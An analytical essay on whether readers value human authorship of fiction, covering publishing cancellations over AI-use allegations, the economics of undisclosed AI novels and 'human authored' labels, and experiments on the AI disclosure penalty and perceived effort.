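Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Orbit, an imprint of Hachette, took it on. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. The day before, the New York Times had shown the company evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. According to Futurism's *Plot Twist*, Hachette said it had already been investigating for weeks. Ballard denies using AI herself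 and blames an editor she hired to work on the self-published version. In April, the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) noted that there was still no consensus about how the book was written.

Thélyson Orélien's publishers were slower to drop his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. On 14 October, MTL Blog's *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* (2026) reported that Éditions du Boréal, his Canadian publisher, would keep selling it. Boréal said it could not verify the manuscript's history before September 2025, when it received the text, and that demanding proof from authors was not its job. A week later it announced that AI had played a part after all, according to Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026). An outside analysis had found traces of AI in the metadata of certain files, but Boréal could not establish what the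 AI had done, as Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) reports. (Entangled Text sells AI writing tools.)

Orélien says that he began the novel in 2017, finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019 and used no AI for any of it. He was still disputing the accusation when Boréal parted ways with him, according to ntv's *Verlag trennt sich von Autor Thélyson Orélien* (2026). On 13 November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its translation, planned for spring 2027, as Knipphals reports in *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (2026). That article's headline calls the novel "AI-written", a stronger claim than any Boréal said it had established.

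In the most expensive case, Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, had offered more than $2 million for Jerry Falade's unpublished thriller *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* and a second book, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Fourteen bidders had competed. Then an editor noticed possible signs of AI, and Falade's agents withdrew the book because they could no longer authenticate "how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026) reports that the e-mail giving this reason also called the book an "incredible manuscript".

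Doubt about the origin of Falade's manuscript was enough to end the sale, though he denies using AI to write or edit it. In Foster's *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses* (2026), he blames racial bias, saying that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or disrupted that year over suspicions about AI, while popular white writers who mention using it are "still doing fine". The agency had chosen not to use AI-detection software, and one of its agents, Marc Gerald, had found Falade's account of how he wrote the book "clear and credible".

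### Why cancellations are weak evidence about readers

Falade's agents did not change their minds about the quality of the writing, so a lower opinion of the writing is unlikely to explain the collapse. A publisher buys the right to sell a book, and AI use can make that right worth less even if no reader cares who wrote it. The collapse therefore does not show that the trade values human authorship at $2 million.

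Copyright is the clearest example, because American law does not protect text that AI generated. Suppose a publisher expects to earn $3 million from a thriller if nobody else may sell it, and $500,000 if anyone may copy it. With the copyright secure, an offer of $2 million is sensible. If the publisher comes to think there is an even chance that AI wrote nearly all of the text, the expected earnings fall to

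$$0.5 \times 3{,}000{,}000 + 0.5 \times 500{,}000 = 1{,}750{,}000$$

dollars, and the same offer would lose money. Readers' tastes do not enter the calculation. A film studio has the same worry about buying the rights to a story, and Film Stories' *The book deal* links the collapse of Falade's deal to copyright concerns.

Publishers may also withdraw work because of a contract. The publisher Tor pulled the cover of a fantasy novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that the artwork involved generative AI. According to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), both the author's contract and the art contract had banned generative AI. Those clauses gave Tor grounds to withdraw the cover whether or not book buyers would have minded.

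Publishers also care about honesty. Hachette expects its authors to disclose AI use, and Rowohlt justified its decision to drop Orélien's novel by saying that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). A publisher might sell an openly AI-written novel and still drop an author who had concealed using AI, just as it might drop a memoirist who had secretly hired a ghostwriter. If a publisher refused a novel whose author had declared the AI use from the start and whose copyright was safe, that would be much better evidence of what publishers think readers want.

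Publishers have reputations to protect among writers as well as readers. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which quotes a Guardian feature, mentions a theory that publishing houses are afraid of alienating a handful of top writers, almost all of whom oppose AI. Seventy prominent authors asked the five largest publishers to promise never to release books created by a machine, and the publishers did not promise. They may expect such books to sell eventually, as one literary agent suspects, or just dislike binding themselves.

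Sales after an accusation of AI use would be more direct evidence. In October, Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reported that sales of Orélien's novel were slowing. But the novel had just been dropped from contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, and Orélien was also facing accusations of plagiarism. Sales of a successful novel also usually slow eventually. Without a similar novel that had the same setbacks but no AI accusation, nobody can say how many buyers the accusation put off.

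### AI novels that readers buy without being told

Readers buy AI-written fiction in large quantities when nobody tells them that AI wrote it. Coral Hart, a romance novelist who publishes for Amazon's Kindle, told the Guardian that she had used AI to write 370 novels under 21 pen names since 2025. She put her earnings at "high six figures". If that means between $700,000 and $1 million, the average novel earned about $1,900 to $2,700, which is a good return for a book that takes a day or two to produce.

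Much of this money depends on people reading the books, because Hart publishes through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that pays authors by the page read. A novel that readers abandon after ten pages earns almost nothing. Her income is therefore good evidence that many romance readers find the prose acceptable. It doesn't show that they would have kept reading if they had known how the books were written, just as van Meegeren's early success doesn't show that collectors wanted forgeries.

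Hart evidently expects a label penalty. She advises other authors not to disclose AI use unless the law requires it, because those who do "get death threats, they get called names, they're ousted". But the people who send threats may be other writers, or readers who would never have bought the book. An author could reasonably hide AI use to avoid a few hundred angry strangers even if most customers were indifferent.

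Hart is an extreme case, but undisclosed AI text may be common. A study led by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also ran the experiment on imitating famous authors, estimates that around a fifth of recently self-published books contain at least 25% AI-generated text. Amazon requires authors who publish through Kindle to tell the company if they used AI, but that does not by itself inform readers.

### What happens when buyers cannot check

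Human authorship is a credence attribute for readers, meaning that they can't verify it even after reading the book. The cancelled novels show that it is hard to check even for professionals with access to the author and the files. Boréal had both and concluded that there might never be a definitive answer.

Evidence from outside the text can help show how a book was written. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who denies using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. A dated copy of Orélien's 2019 draft would be stronger evidence, because it would predate ChatGPT by three years. He had been gathering evidence with his publishers but gave up in October. Giving up looks bad, though plenty of honest writers could not produce a seven-year-old file. Someone choosing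 a paperback in a shop sees none of this material.

When buyers cannot tell two kinds of product apart, the less valued kind can drive out the other. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Suppose readers value a novel by a person at 10 and an AI novel at 4, and half of all unlabelled novels are of each kind. A reader who cannot tell which is which will pay the average:

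$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$$

If a novel costs a person 8 to write, every human author loses 1 per novel. They stop writing, only AI-written novels remain, and the price falls to 4 once readers realise this. More generally, if a share $h$ of novels are by people, readers pay $4 + 6h$.

| Share of novels by people | Price | Human author's gain per novel |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 0 |
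| Half | 7 | −1 |
| None | 4 | No human authors left |

Human authors can stay in business alongside some undisclosed AI novels, but not once those make up more than a third of the market. Losing the human authors is wasteful, because readers would have paid 10 for a novel that costs 8 to write. The result is also misleading, because a shop full of AI novels selling at 4 would make it look as if readers do not care about human authors, when they value a human-written novel at 6 more. Love letters lose their meaning in much the same way when anyone can produce one with little effort.

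Real publishing differs from the example in ways that mostly help human authors. Readers know some writers by reputation, and many people write novels for far less than their time is worth. Even so, 39% of 258 published British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. But that income includes earnings from other work that supports their writing, so the survey does not show that hidden AI novels are pushing down the price of human ones.

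### Labels for human-written books

One remedy is to label novels written by people. In March 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, launched a "human authored" logo that authors and publishers can download and put on their books. Waring (2026) reports in *Should we label books as written by humans?* that the logo allows the use of AI for planning, research and anything else except generating text. Waring finds this disturbing and asks whether a plan made by AI also compromises a book's humanity. The Authors Guild in the US is a little stricter about its own mark, and considers a plot and characters developed by AI to be outside the mark's spirit.

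Both schemes mainly certify who chose the words, not how much effort went into them. They therefore suit readers who want a human author better than readers who want to reward hard work.

A label's value depends on what stops authors who don't qualify from using it. A scheme that doesn't inspect drafts or files has to rely on the author's declaration. The Authors Guild licenses its mark, so an author who misuses it is at least breaking an agreement. In the example above, an AI author who earns 4 honestly could earn up to 10 by adding a false label.

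Some cheating would be tolerable. Suppose human and AI novels are equally numerous, every human novel carries the label, and a share $f$ of the AI novels carry it falsely. A labelled novel is then worth

$$\frac{10 + 4f}{1 + f}$$

to readers. This stays above the human author's cost of 8 as long as $f$ is below one half. A label that deterred only six in ten dishonest authors would therefore keep human authors in business, although readers would be paying less than 10 for the genuine article.

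McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, expect more certification of this kind. They draw on an older theory that formal certification appears when sellers' claims are hard to verify, the market is large enough to cover the fixed costs, and buyers can coordinate. They think human-made work now meets all three conditions. The third seems doubtful for books, since novel readers are scattered and authors' organisations created both labels. The labels are better evidence of what authors want than of what readers will pay for.

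There is little evidence that such labels raise prices. McGurk and Khachaturov cite Cara, a portfolio website for artists that bans AI-generated work, as preliminary evidence that a separate market for human art is forming, but not as evidence of a lasting price premium. For books, a useful test would be to sell the same novel with and without the logo. Comparing labelled books with unlabelled ones would not isolate the logo's effect, because authors who register may also be better known or work harder at publicity.

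### An image marketplace that let AI in

The best sales data are for pictures. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a large website that sells images to customers such as bloggers and businesses. The site sold only human-made images until December 2022, when it began allowing AI-generated ones as long as sellers labelled them. It kept AI images out of some of its markets, including those mainly for editorial use, so Goldberg and Lam could compare markets with and without them. Their sample contained 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and producers.

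According to Waikar's (2025) summary of the results, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, markets with AI images gained 78% more new images a month and had 88% more active sellers, while the number of artists who did not use AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but purchases of human-made images fell. The artists who left were probably weaker, since the average quality of human-made images rose.

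Unlike Hart's readers, these customers had labels identifying the AI images and were spending their own money, and many still bought them. This is strong evidence that people don't generally refuse work they know is AI-made, at least when buying pictures for pamphlets.

The sales figures are weaker evidence that customers place no value on human work. The AI and human images were different pictures, so a customer might have chosen an AI image because it showed the right scene. Sales of human-made images may also have fallen partly because artists switched to AI or stopped selling. A rise in total sales does not reveal preferences either, because some of the new customers may have found nothing suitable before.

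Human artists left a site even though it had labels, which is consistent with the example of the novels, where hidden authorship caused the trouble. Even when buyers know a work's origin, the price gap can exceed what they would pay extra for the origin they prefer, as with diamonds. If labelled AI novels sold for 1 and human ones for 8, a reader willing to pay 6 more for human authorship would still buy the AI novel.

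Customers on the image site might have had a preference of this kind that was too small to outweigh the difference in cost. They also had less reason than a novel reader to care who made the work. A business that buys a picture for a pamphlet wants it for a practical purpose and passes it on to people who may never see the label, whereas someone who buys a novel will usually be the one who spends ten hours reading it.

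## Is it effort that readers reward in a human author?

Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem higher when they believed it had taken 18 hours to write rather than 4. An AI label suggests that the writing took seconds, so readers may rate labeled texts lower because they seem to have taken little effort. If so, a novel should suffer much the same penalty when readers learn that its author wrote it in two weeks, even though a person chose every word.

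Michael Todasco and Joselyn Cesare looked for a link between the label, perceived effort and enjoyment in *Know Your Author*, their fixed-text experiment with short fiction. They asked readers to estimate how long the author had worked on the story and to say how much they liked it.

### Guessing how long a story took

Todasco and Cesare had Claude write two stories, *Firefly Summer* and *The Endless Summer*, from the same prompt. Each was about 200 words long, and each reader saw one of them. A line above the story credited either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing", and a third group saw no author line. Readers rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it, on scales from 1 to 7. They also estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The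 analysis covers the 254 of 300 readers who passed a memory check on the author line and a question about the story.

| Author line | Average of the four ratings | Typical guess at the author's time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

(The typical guesses are geometric means, which keep a few guesses of several days from swamping the rest. The ordinary average for J. Taylor was nearly 19 hours.)

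The sample was too small to confirm the 0.20-point gap between the first two ratings. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI label runs from a fall of 0.64 points to a rise of 0.24. Raj and colleagues found an average penalty of 6.2%, which would be about 0.29 points here. That falls within this interval, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts their result.

The gap in guessed writing time is far too large to be chance. Readers also tended to enjoy a story more when they guessed that it had taken longer to write. The correlation was 0.29 overall and 0.37 among those who thought Claude was the author. This is puzzling because the AI label cut the guesses to a small fraction but made no reliable difference to enjoyment.

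### Two effects that nearly cancel

Todasco and Cesare used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on enjoyment came from changing readers' guesses about how long the text took to write. For *The Endless Summer*, they compared the human and AI labels among 79 readers who gave usable guesses.

The first step measures how much the AI label changed the guesses. On a logarithmic scale it lowered them by 2.476, which means that readers guessed about a twelfth as much time. The second step compares readers who saw the same label but guessed differently. Each extra unit on the logarithmic scale, or a guess about 2.7 times as long, went with 0.401 points more enjoyment. Multiplying the two gives the part that runs through guessed time:

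$$-2.476 \times 0.401 \approx -0.99$$

The remaining part of the label's effect was +1.11 points, so the total was

$$-0.99 + 1.11 \approx +0.11$$

Taken literally, the results mean that Claude's name lowered readers' enjoyment of the story by a point because they thought the work had been quick, and raised it by slightly more than a point for some other reason. Perhaps readers were impressed that an AI model could write so well.

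That second effect is suspiciously large. An advantage of 1.11 points on a seven-point scale would be nearly four times the size of a 6.2% penalty. The effect also almost vanished for *Firefly Summer*, where the analysis gives −0.61 points through guessed time and +0.05 by other routes. The same model wrote both stories from the same prompt, so it is hard to see why its name would help one so much more than the other. More likely, guessed time matters less to enjoyment than the 0.401 implies.

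### Enjoyment may come first

Todasco and Cesare assigned the labels at random, but readers made their own guesses. Someone who enjoys a story may conclude that the author worked hard on it. Some readers may also be generous in all their answers, giving both high ratings and long estimates.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that neither the label nor effort affects enjoyment. Readers guess how long the text took to write, starting from 6 minutes for a text labeled as an AI model's and 148 for one labeled as a person's. They then triple the guess for every point their enjoyment is above 5 and divide it by three for every point below.

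| Enjoyment out of 7 | Guess under the AI label | Guess under the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 minute | 28 minutes |
| 5.0 | 6 minutes | 148 minutes |
| 6.5 | 31 minutes | 769 minutes |

A mediation analysis separates the effect of the label from that of guessed time by comparing readers who made the same guess under different labels. Among readers who guessed around 30 minutes, those with the AI label loved the story and those with the human label disliked it, so the AI label seems to add three points. Since the total effect is zero, the analysis must also show a loss of three points through guessed time, though neither effect is real. In a real experiment, guesses also vary for unrelated reasons, which would shrink the two figures together, perhaps to something like the −0.99 and +1.11 for *The Endless Summer*.

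One detail in the data fits this explanation. Among readers who saw J. Taylor's name, those who read *Firefly Summer* enjoyed it more than the others enjoyed *The Endless Summer* (5.44 against 4.79) and guessed that it had taken longer to write. Both groups saw the same author line, so something in the story must have raised the guesses. Enjoying the story may have raised them, but readers may instead have enjoyed it because it looked more carefully written. Todasco and Cesare found this difference while exploring the data and treat it only as descriptive.

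Kruger and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning the hours at random. But their experiment did not include an AI author, so it cannot show how much of an AI label's effect comes from effort.

### A survey on visible struggle

People readily say they value effort. For *Struggle Premium*, a survey from April 2026, Nazneen Sultana and colleagues questioned 70 people, most of them students, who regularly looked at or read creative work online. Given a choice between two similar works, 72.9% said they would pay more for the human-made one.

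Respondents chose between two works, "one by a human with visible effort, and one by AI with no ...". Someone who cares only about effort would prefer the first, as would someone who cares only about human authorship. The survey did not include a choice between an effortless work by a person and a laborious one by AI, which would have distinguished these two kinds of respondent.

It was also a cross-sectional survey, in which everyone answered the same questions at one point in time. The researchers did not randomly vary how much effort people saw, so they cannot show that seeing it raises a work's value. Sultana and colleagues write that signs of effort improved opinions of AI-generated work, but they report no ratings of AI work with and without such signs. They ranked those signs, with videos of the work in progress at the top and mistakes much lower, by asking what makes effort visible.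 A person could recognise a video as proof of hard work without caring how hard the artist worked.

The answers may have been even more one-sided than the survey suggests. The average preference was 1.73 on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI". Sultana and colleagues take this low number to mean that people had little inclination to distinguish the two works. But if 1 stood for "definitely human" and 5 for "definitely AI", it means people strongly preferred the human one.

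### Authenticity

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, compared effort with other explanations in a much larger sample. In one of their experiments, 2,753 people read a short piece of prose by ChatGPT and rated how much they enjoyed it, how much effort it seemed to have taken, and how authentic, human, moving and meaningful it was. The researchers then estimated the AI label's effect on enjoyment while holding one of the other ratings constant. The figures below are for third-person prose, on a seven-point scale.

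| Rating held constant | Effect of the AI label on enjoyment |
|---|---|
| None | −0.24 |
| Effort | +0.30 |
| Authenticity | 0.00 |
| Humanness | −0.01 |
| Emotional response | −0.02 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.05 |

Holding perceived effort constant turns the penalty into an advantage, much as it did for *The Endless Summer*, and probably for the same reason. Few readers think that ChatGPT put a lot of effort into a story, and those who do probably enjoyed it.

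Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes authenticity as the strongest of the factors the researchers measured. In this experiment, however, the estimated effect through effort was larger, at −0.54 points compared with −0.24 through authenticity. Authenticity is still the better explanation because it accounts for the penalty almost exactly and gave similar results across experiments. Raj and colleagues also found that texts with higher authenticity ratings still did better after the researchers controlled for every other explanation they had measured.

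But three of the other ratings explain the penalty nearly as well. People who enjoy a story will probably also call it authentic, human, moving and meaningful, so each of these ratings could appear to explain the penalty even if it didn't cause it. Because the ratings are so closely connected, this kind of analysis can't show which of them, if any, is the cause.

### How creators see their own work

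Authenticity may depend on more than effort for writers and artists too. *Made in the Image of the Creator*, a 2026 paper by Jessica Carson, Paul Hanel and Wijnand Van Tilburg, reports three studies in which 651 people each recalled one piece of creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rated both. The researchers found a gap in authenticity between the two, but it reflects how creators felt about their own work, since no audiences took part. In the second study, which had 250 participants in Britain, they also checked which differences remained after they controlled for effort.

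| Creators' average rating, out of 7 | Made alone | Made with AI | Difference after controlling for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 | Remained |
| Connection between the work and the self | 5.43 | 4.15 | Remained |
| Love in the work | 5.60 | 3.92 | Remained |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 | Remained |
| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 | Remained |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 | Disappeared |
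| Making it for its own sake | 4.81 | 4.21 | Disappeared |
| Expensiveness | 3.19 | 2.83 | Reversed |

Creators seem to have judged quality partly by effort, since they thought their AI-assisted work was about as good as their other work when both took equal effort. Even then, the AI-assisted work felt less like their own. They considered it worth less money before effort was taken into account, but worth more than their other work at equal effort.

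This comparison has an advantage over those with readers. Each person rated two works, so someone who gives high marks to everything would raise both ratings without changing the gap. But the participants chose which works to recall, and they may use AI mostly for projects they care less about, so the love may have been missing before they used AI. The works also differed in kind. In the second study, 59 people recalled a craft or hobby project they had made alone, and only 25 recalled one made with AI.

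Carson and colleagues think love largely explains the gap in authenticity, and they tried to test this in their third study. They asked half of 200 Americans to describe the parts of their solo work that they had felt passionate about, and the other half to describe the parts that had left them cold. The first group's average love rating was 5.97 and the second's was 5.64, a difference that could easily be chance, and their authenticity ratings were almost the same. The study therefore could not show that more love makes a work feel more authentic. The researchers suspect that people's love for their own work is hard to change with this sort of prompting.

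A creator's feelings are also a poor guide to a reader's. A novelist may feel no attachment to a chapter that AI helped to write, while readers find it as personal as the rest. Carson and colleagues say they would most like to study next whether readers share the creator's feelings.

### The sense of another mind

Some readers seem to miss the person they had imagined behind the words. One participant in the experiment by Nakano and colleagues had thought a persuasive text was well written, but marked it down after learning that AI had supplied 20% of it, because it now felt as if it "lacked a soul". Quality inference does not explain this comment, since the reader did not take back the praise. The reader also did not complain that the author had been lazy.

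Figures from Raj and colleagues seem to support this explanation. For the prize-winning stories, the AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.39 points. When they held constant how readers rated the author's emotional capabilities, the label raised it by 0.21 points. So the whole penalty might appear to come from the belief that AI cannot feel.

They had already tested something close to that belief by randomly assigning some readers to read the article about AI's emotional abilities, and the penalty stayed about the same. This illustrates why an experiment that changes a belief is stronger evidence than a statistical analysis of beliefs people already hold.

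Still, a reader can accept that AI recognises grief without thinking that it has ever grieved, and one article is unlikely to change that view. If AI wrote the line about burying a father in April, such a reader would not think it described anyone's memory.

If readers want another person's mind behind a text, then effort matters to them only as a sign that a person wrote it. They would be content with a poem that a person wrote in ten minutes, and a week of computing by an AI model would not make up for the lack of a human author. Todasco and Cesare's results do not fit this perfectly, since among readers who believed Claude had written the story, those who guessed that it took longer to write still enjoyed it more. But this may again only mean that liking the story led readers to guess a longer time.

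### Favour towards people or dislike of AI

Readers could value a text more under a human name than under an AI name because the human name helps or because the AI name hurts. The difference matters to a publisher deciding whether to print a "human authored" logo on a book that would otherwise say nothing about how it was written. The logo might win readers if a human name helps, but if an AI name hurts, the book might do just as well without it.

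Studies of pictures suggest that viewers favour human artists. Neef and colleagues interpreted their results this way, and *Struggle Premium* cites an earlier study by Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) as reaching the same conclusion.

*The human-authorship halo* compared judgments of literary passages shown with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The 556 human judges favoured the human label by 13.7 percentage points, and 13 AI models given the same task favoured it by 34.3 points. A wish to meet another mind is unlikely to explain the models' choices. The models probably learned to associate human authorship with literary merit from their training text, and people may have learned the same association from one another. If so, people's bias would be closer to an inference about quality than to a preference for how the text was made.

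*Know Your Author* included a group that saw no author's name, but its results do not settle why the labels affected ratings. That group gave the lowest ratings. At face value, both names helped the stories and J. Taylor's helped more, which would mean that readers favour people and do not dislike AI. But the differences were too small to rule out chance, and the missing author line may itself have made the story seem less finished.

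Readers without a label also form their own idea of the author. Their typical guess of 75 minutes was much closer to the guess for J. Taylor than to the one for Claude. If each of them had simply assumed either a person or an AI model, and guessed as the labelled readers did, about four in five must have assumed a person:

$$0.78 \times \ln 148 + 0.22 \times \ln 6 \approx \ln 73$$

This is only a rough estimate, but it means the group was not neutral. Comparing it with the group that saw J. Taylor's name mostly compares people who assumed the author was human with people who knew. A small difference between the groups would be weak evidence about whether readers favour human authors.

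Attitudes towards AI are better evidence that some readers do dislike it. Todasco and Cesare asked people how positive they were about AI. Readers whose attitude was one standard deviation more positive gave a recommendation 1.17 points higher for a story under Claude's name, but only 0.39 points higher for one under J. Taylor's. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label, and those with a high opinion had no clear preference. A general fondness for human authors would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the pattern rests on a single question about attitudes, and they report testing it on only one rating, recommendations.

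The dislike does not seem to come from feeling personally threatened. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues measured whether people felt the text threatened their identity, and that feeling did not account for the dislike.

### Objections to how AI models learn

Some readers may rate AI writing lower for moral reasons. Companies have trained AI models on huge numbers of books, often without asking the authors, and a reader who thinks this is theft may not want to praise the result. Such a reader could believe that an AI story is excellent and took at least as much skill as a human one, but that it would still be wrong to reward it.

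Raj and colleagues found that readers marked down a text by a person who had used AI as much as a text by AI alone. If readers rewarded effort, they should have penalized the first text less, because it presumably took a person more work. An objection to the AI's training data could explain the equal penalty, since it applies in full to both texts. But it should also apply in full when a writer uses AI only for editing, and Li and colleagues found that readers reacted less strongly to AI editing than to AI-generated content.

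The evidence on moral reactions is too broad to show how much training data matters. *Made in the Image of the Creator* lists moral disgust among the factors that statistically explain why audiences turn against AI-assisted work, citing Kirk and Givi (2025). But people can feel disgust at being deceived, or at someone handing a personal task to a machine, without thinking about training data. The creators in Carson and colleagues' second study reported more disgust and guilt about their AI-assisted work, though the averages were below 2 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that those creators felt they were cheating or deceiving others, which is also not a complaint about training data.

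Abel and Johnson's readers offered about as much money for ChatGPT's ending as for Brown's, which is a little evidence against a widespread boycott. But their payments did not obviously go to an AI company, so a reader who boycotts AI on principle might have seen no harm in finding out how the story ended.

Readers who object to AI writing because models are trained on books without the writers' consent or payment have a process preference, since they care how a text was made as well as what it is like. But they don't have a preference for human words, because they would accept a story by a model trained only on books whose writers had agreed and been paid, just as a buyer who objects only to mines would accept a laboratory-grown diamond.

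## Which experiments could separate effort from quality?

An AI label simultaneously changes readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem, how much effort it took and how good it is. Mediation analysis cannot reliably separate the effects of those beliefs, so a better experiment would change one belief at a time.

### Crossing the real author with the stated one

An experiment can separate the effect of the text from that of the label by pairing each real author with each stated author, as *Bot or not* did. Researchers can then measure the label's effect by comparing responses to the same text under different labels, and the text's effect by comparing texts while keeping the label the same.

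*The human-authorship halo* used a version of this design. The human passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. GPT-4 retold the incident in thirty of those styles. Readers saw both versions and picked the one that better matched the style. They picked GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped.

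Let $t$ be the percentage points that GPT-4 gains from its wording, and $l$ the points it loses when its version carries the AI label and Queneau's carries the human one. Then

$$50 + t - l = 47.8 \qquad 50 + t + l = 61.5$$

which gives $t \approx 4.7$ and $l \approx 6.9$. Readers slightly preferred GPT-4's wording, and honest labels more than cancelled its lead. These figures imply that readers without labels should pick GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time. The actual figure was 55.3%.

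The human label also named Queneau, so some of the 6.9 points may reflect a famous writer's prestige. The researchers repeated the test with plainer labels, but only with AI models as judges. An experiment about human authorship should credit a poet nobody has heard of.

This design cannot separate effort from authorship, even with an unknown poet, because readers will assume that the poet took longer than the AI model did.

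### Assigning effort and authorship separately

The next step is to give readers the same poem and vary what they are told about who composed it and how long a person worked on it. *Know Your Author* ends by calling for experiments that assign effort directly, for both human and AI work. One condition could combine long effort with AI authorship by telling readers that a person read hundreds of AI drafts and picked one.

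Here is an invented set of results, showing what readers pay on average for a printed copy of the poem.

| Who composed the words | Long effort | Short effort |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $5.00 | $4.20 |
| AI model | $4.00 (a person chose it from hundreds of drafts) | $3.20 (one prompt) |

Long effort adds $0.80 and human authorship adds $1.00, each regardless of the other. An ordinary label experiment would probably find a gap of about $1.80, because readers would imagine a hard-working poet and an AI model that answered a single prompt. It could not show how much of that gap was due to effort.

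There is some evidence for this order. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes an experiment on the same four combinations. People rated high-effort human work the most creative, followed by low-effort human work, high-effort AI work and low-effort AI work. The experiment measured ratings rather than payments, and the review found very little other research in which people were told how much effort an AI work had taken.

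The comparison is fair only if the hours match. If readers hear that the poet spent twenty hours writing, they should also hear that the other person spent twenty hours reading drafts. Otherwise part of the $1.00 for human authorship would be for extra effort. Even at equal hours, picking a draft may sound easier than writing one. The researchers could ask a separate group how demanding the work in each description sounds, and adjust the descriptions until the answers match.

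### Showing readers a blind rating

Readers in this example may pay more for a poem that took more effort because they value the effort itself, or because they think it makes the poem better. To find out, the researchers could give four more groups the same descriptions and a rating from readers who had judged the poem without knowing its origin. Suppose these groups pay $4.60 when told that a person worked on the poem for a long time, $4.30 when told that a person wrote it in a short time, $3.90 when told that it was chosen from hundreds of AI drafts, and $3.60 when told that it came from a single AI prompt.

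| What adds to the price | Without the rating | With the rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long effort | $0.80 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Human authorship | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.30 |

The rating brings the four prices closer together but leaves the average payment at $4.10, so it has not made the poem seem better or worse overall. Quality inference predicts this, since readers who know how good a poem is have less need to guess from its origin. In this example, the extra amount readers pay for effort falls by more than half and the extra for authorship by less than a third, which suggests that readers treat effort mostly as a clue to quality but value authorship mainly for other reasons.

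The remaining $0.70 is only an upper bound on what readers would pay for human authorship itself, because they may not fully trust other people's taste. Let $G$ be the part of the original $1.00 that comes from guessing at quality, $R$ the rest, and $w$ the share of the guesswork that the rating replaces. Then

$$G + R = 1.00 \qquad (1 - w)G + R = 0.70$$

so $wG = 0.30$. If readers trust the rating completely, $w = 1$ and $R$ is $0.70. If they trust it halfway, $G$ is $0.60 and $R$ is only $0.40.

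The figures for effort narrow the range. For effort, $wG$ is $0.50, and $G$ can be at most $0.80 unless readers dislike effort, so $w$ is at least 0.625. If readers trust the rating as much when they think about authorship, $R$ for authorship is between $0.52 and $0.70. But $R$ also includes everything else that the rating doesn't change, such as greater enjoyment of the text or a wish to support writers, so the direct value of human authorship could be well below $0.52.

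The upper bound also assumes that readers expect people to write better than AI models. A reader who expects AI models to write better would pay less for the poet's work for that reason, which would hide some of the direct value.

The prices might also converge because a number on the page distracts readers from the story behind the poem. To test this, another group could see an equally prominent number unrelated to quality, such as the poem's word count. The researchers could also vary how many people supplied the rating. If payments keep converging as the panel grows from 5 readers to 500, some readers who saw the smaller panel's rating were still guessing at quality from the poem's origin.

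### Telling readers before or after they read

A blind rating does not show whether the author's name changes the experience of reading, but researchers can test this by telling some readers the name before they read and others after. *Try it, you'll like it* used this design with beer that contained vinegar. Learning about the vinegar lowered people's opinion of the beer significantly only if they learned before tasting it.

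In a reading experiment, some readers would learn who wrote the poem before they saw it. Others would learn only after it had disappeared from the screen, just before they named a price. Suppose human authorship adds $1.00 to that price when readers learn about it beforehand and $0.65 when they learn about it afterwards. The $0.35 difference must come from something that happens during reading.

Reading differs from drinking, though, because a reader can reinterpret a poem from memory. Someone who was moved by "I buried my father in April" and then hears that an AI model wrote it may decide that the line was empty. The $0.65 could therefore include a change in what the poem means to the reader, as well as any direct value of human authorship. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on pictures in which late disclosure did lower ratings: people rated an image without knowing its origin, then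 rated it lower after learning that AI had made it. The request for a second rating may have suggested that they should change their minds, so asking each reader for only one price would be safer.

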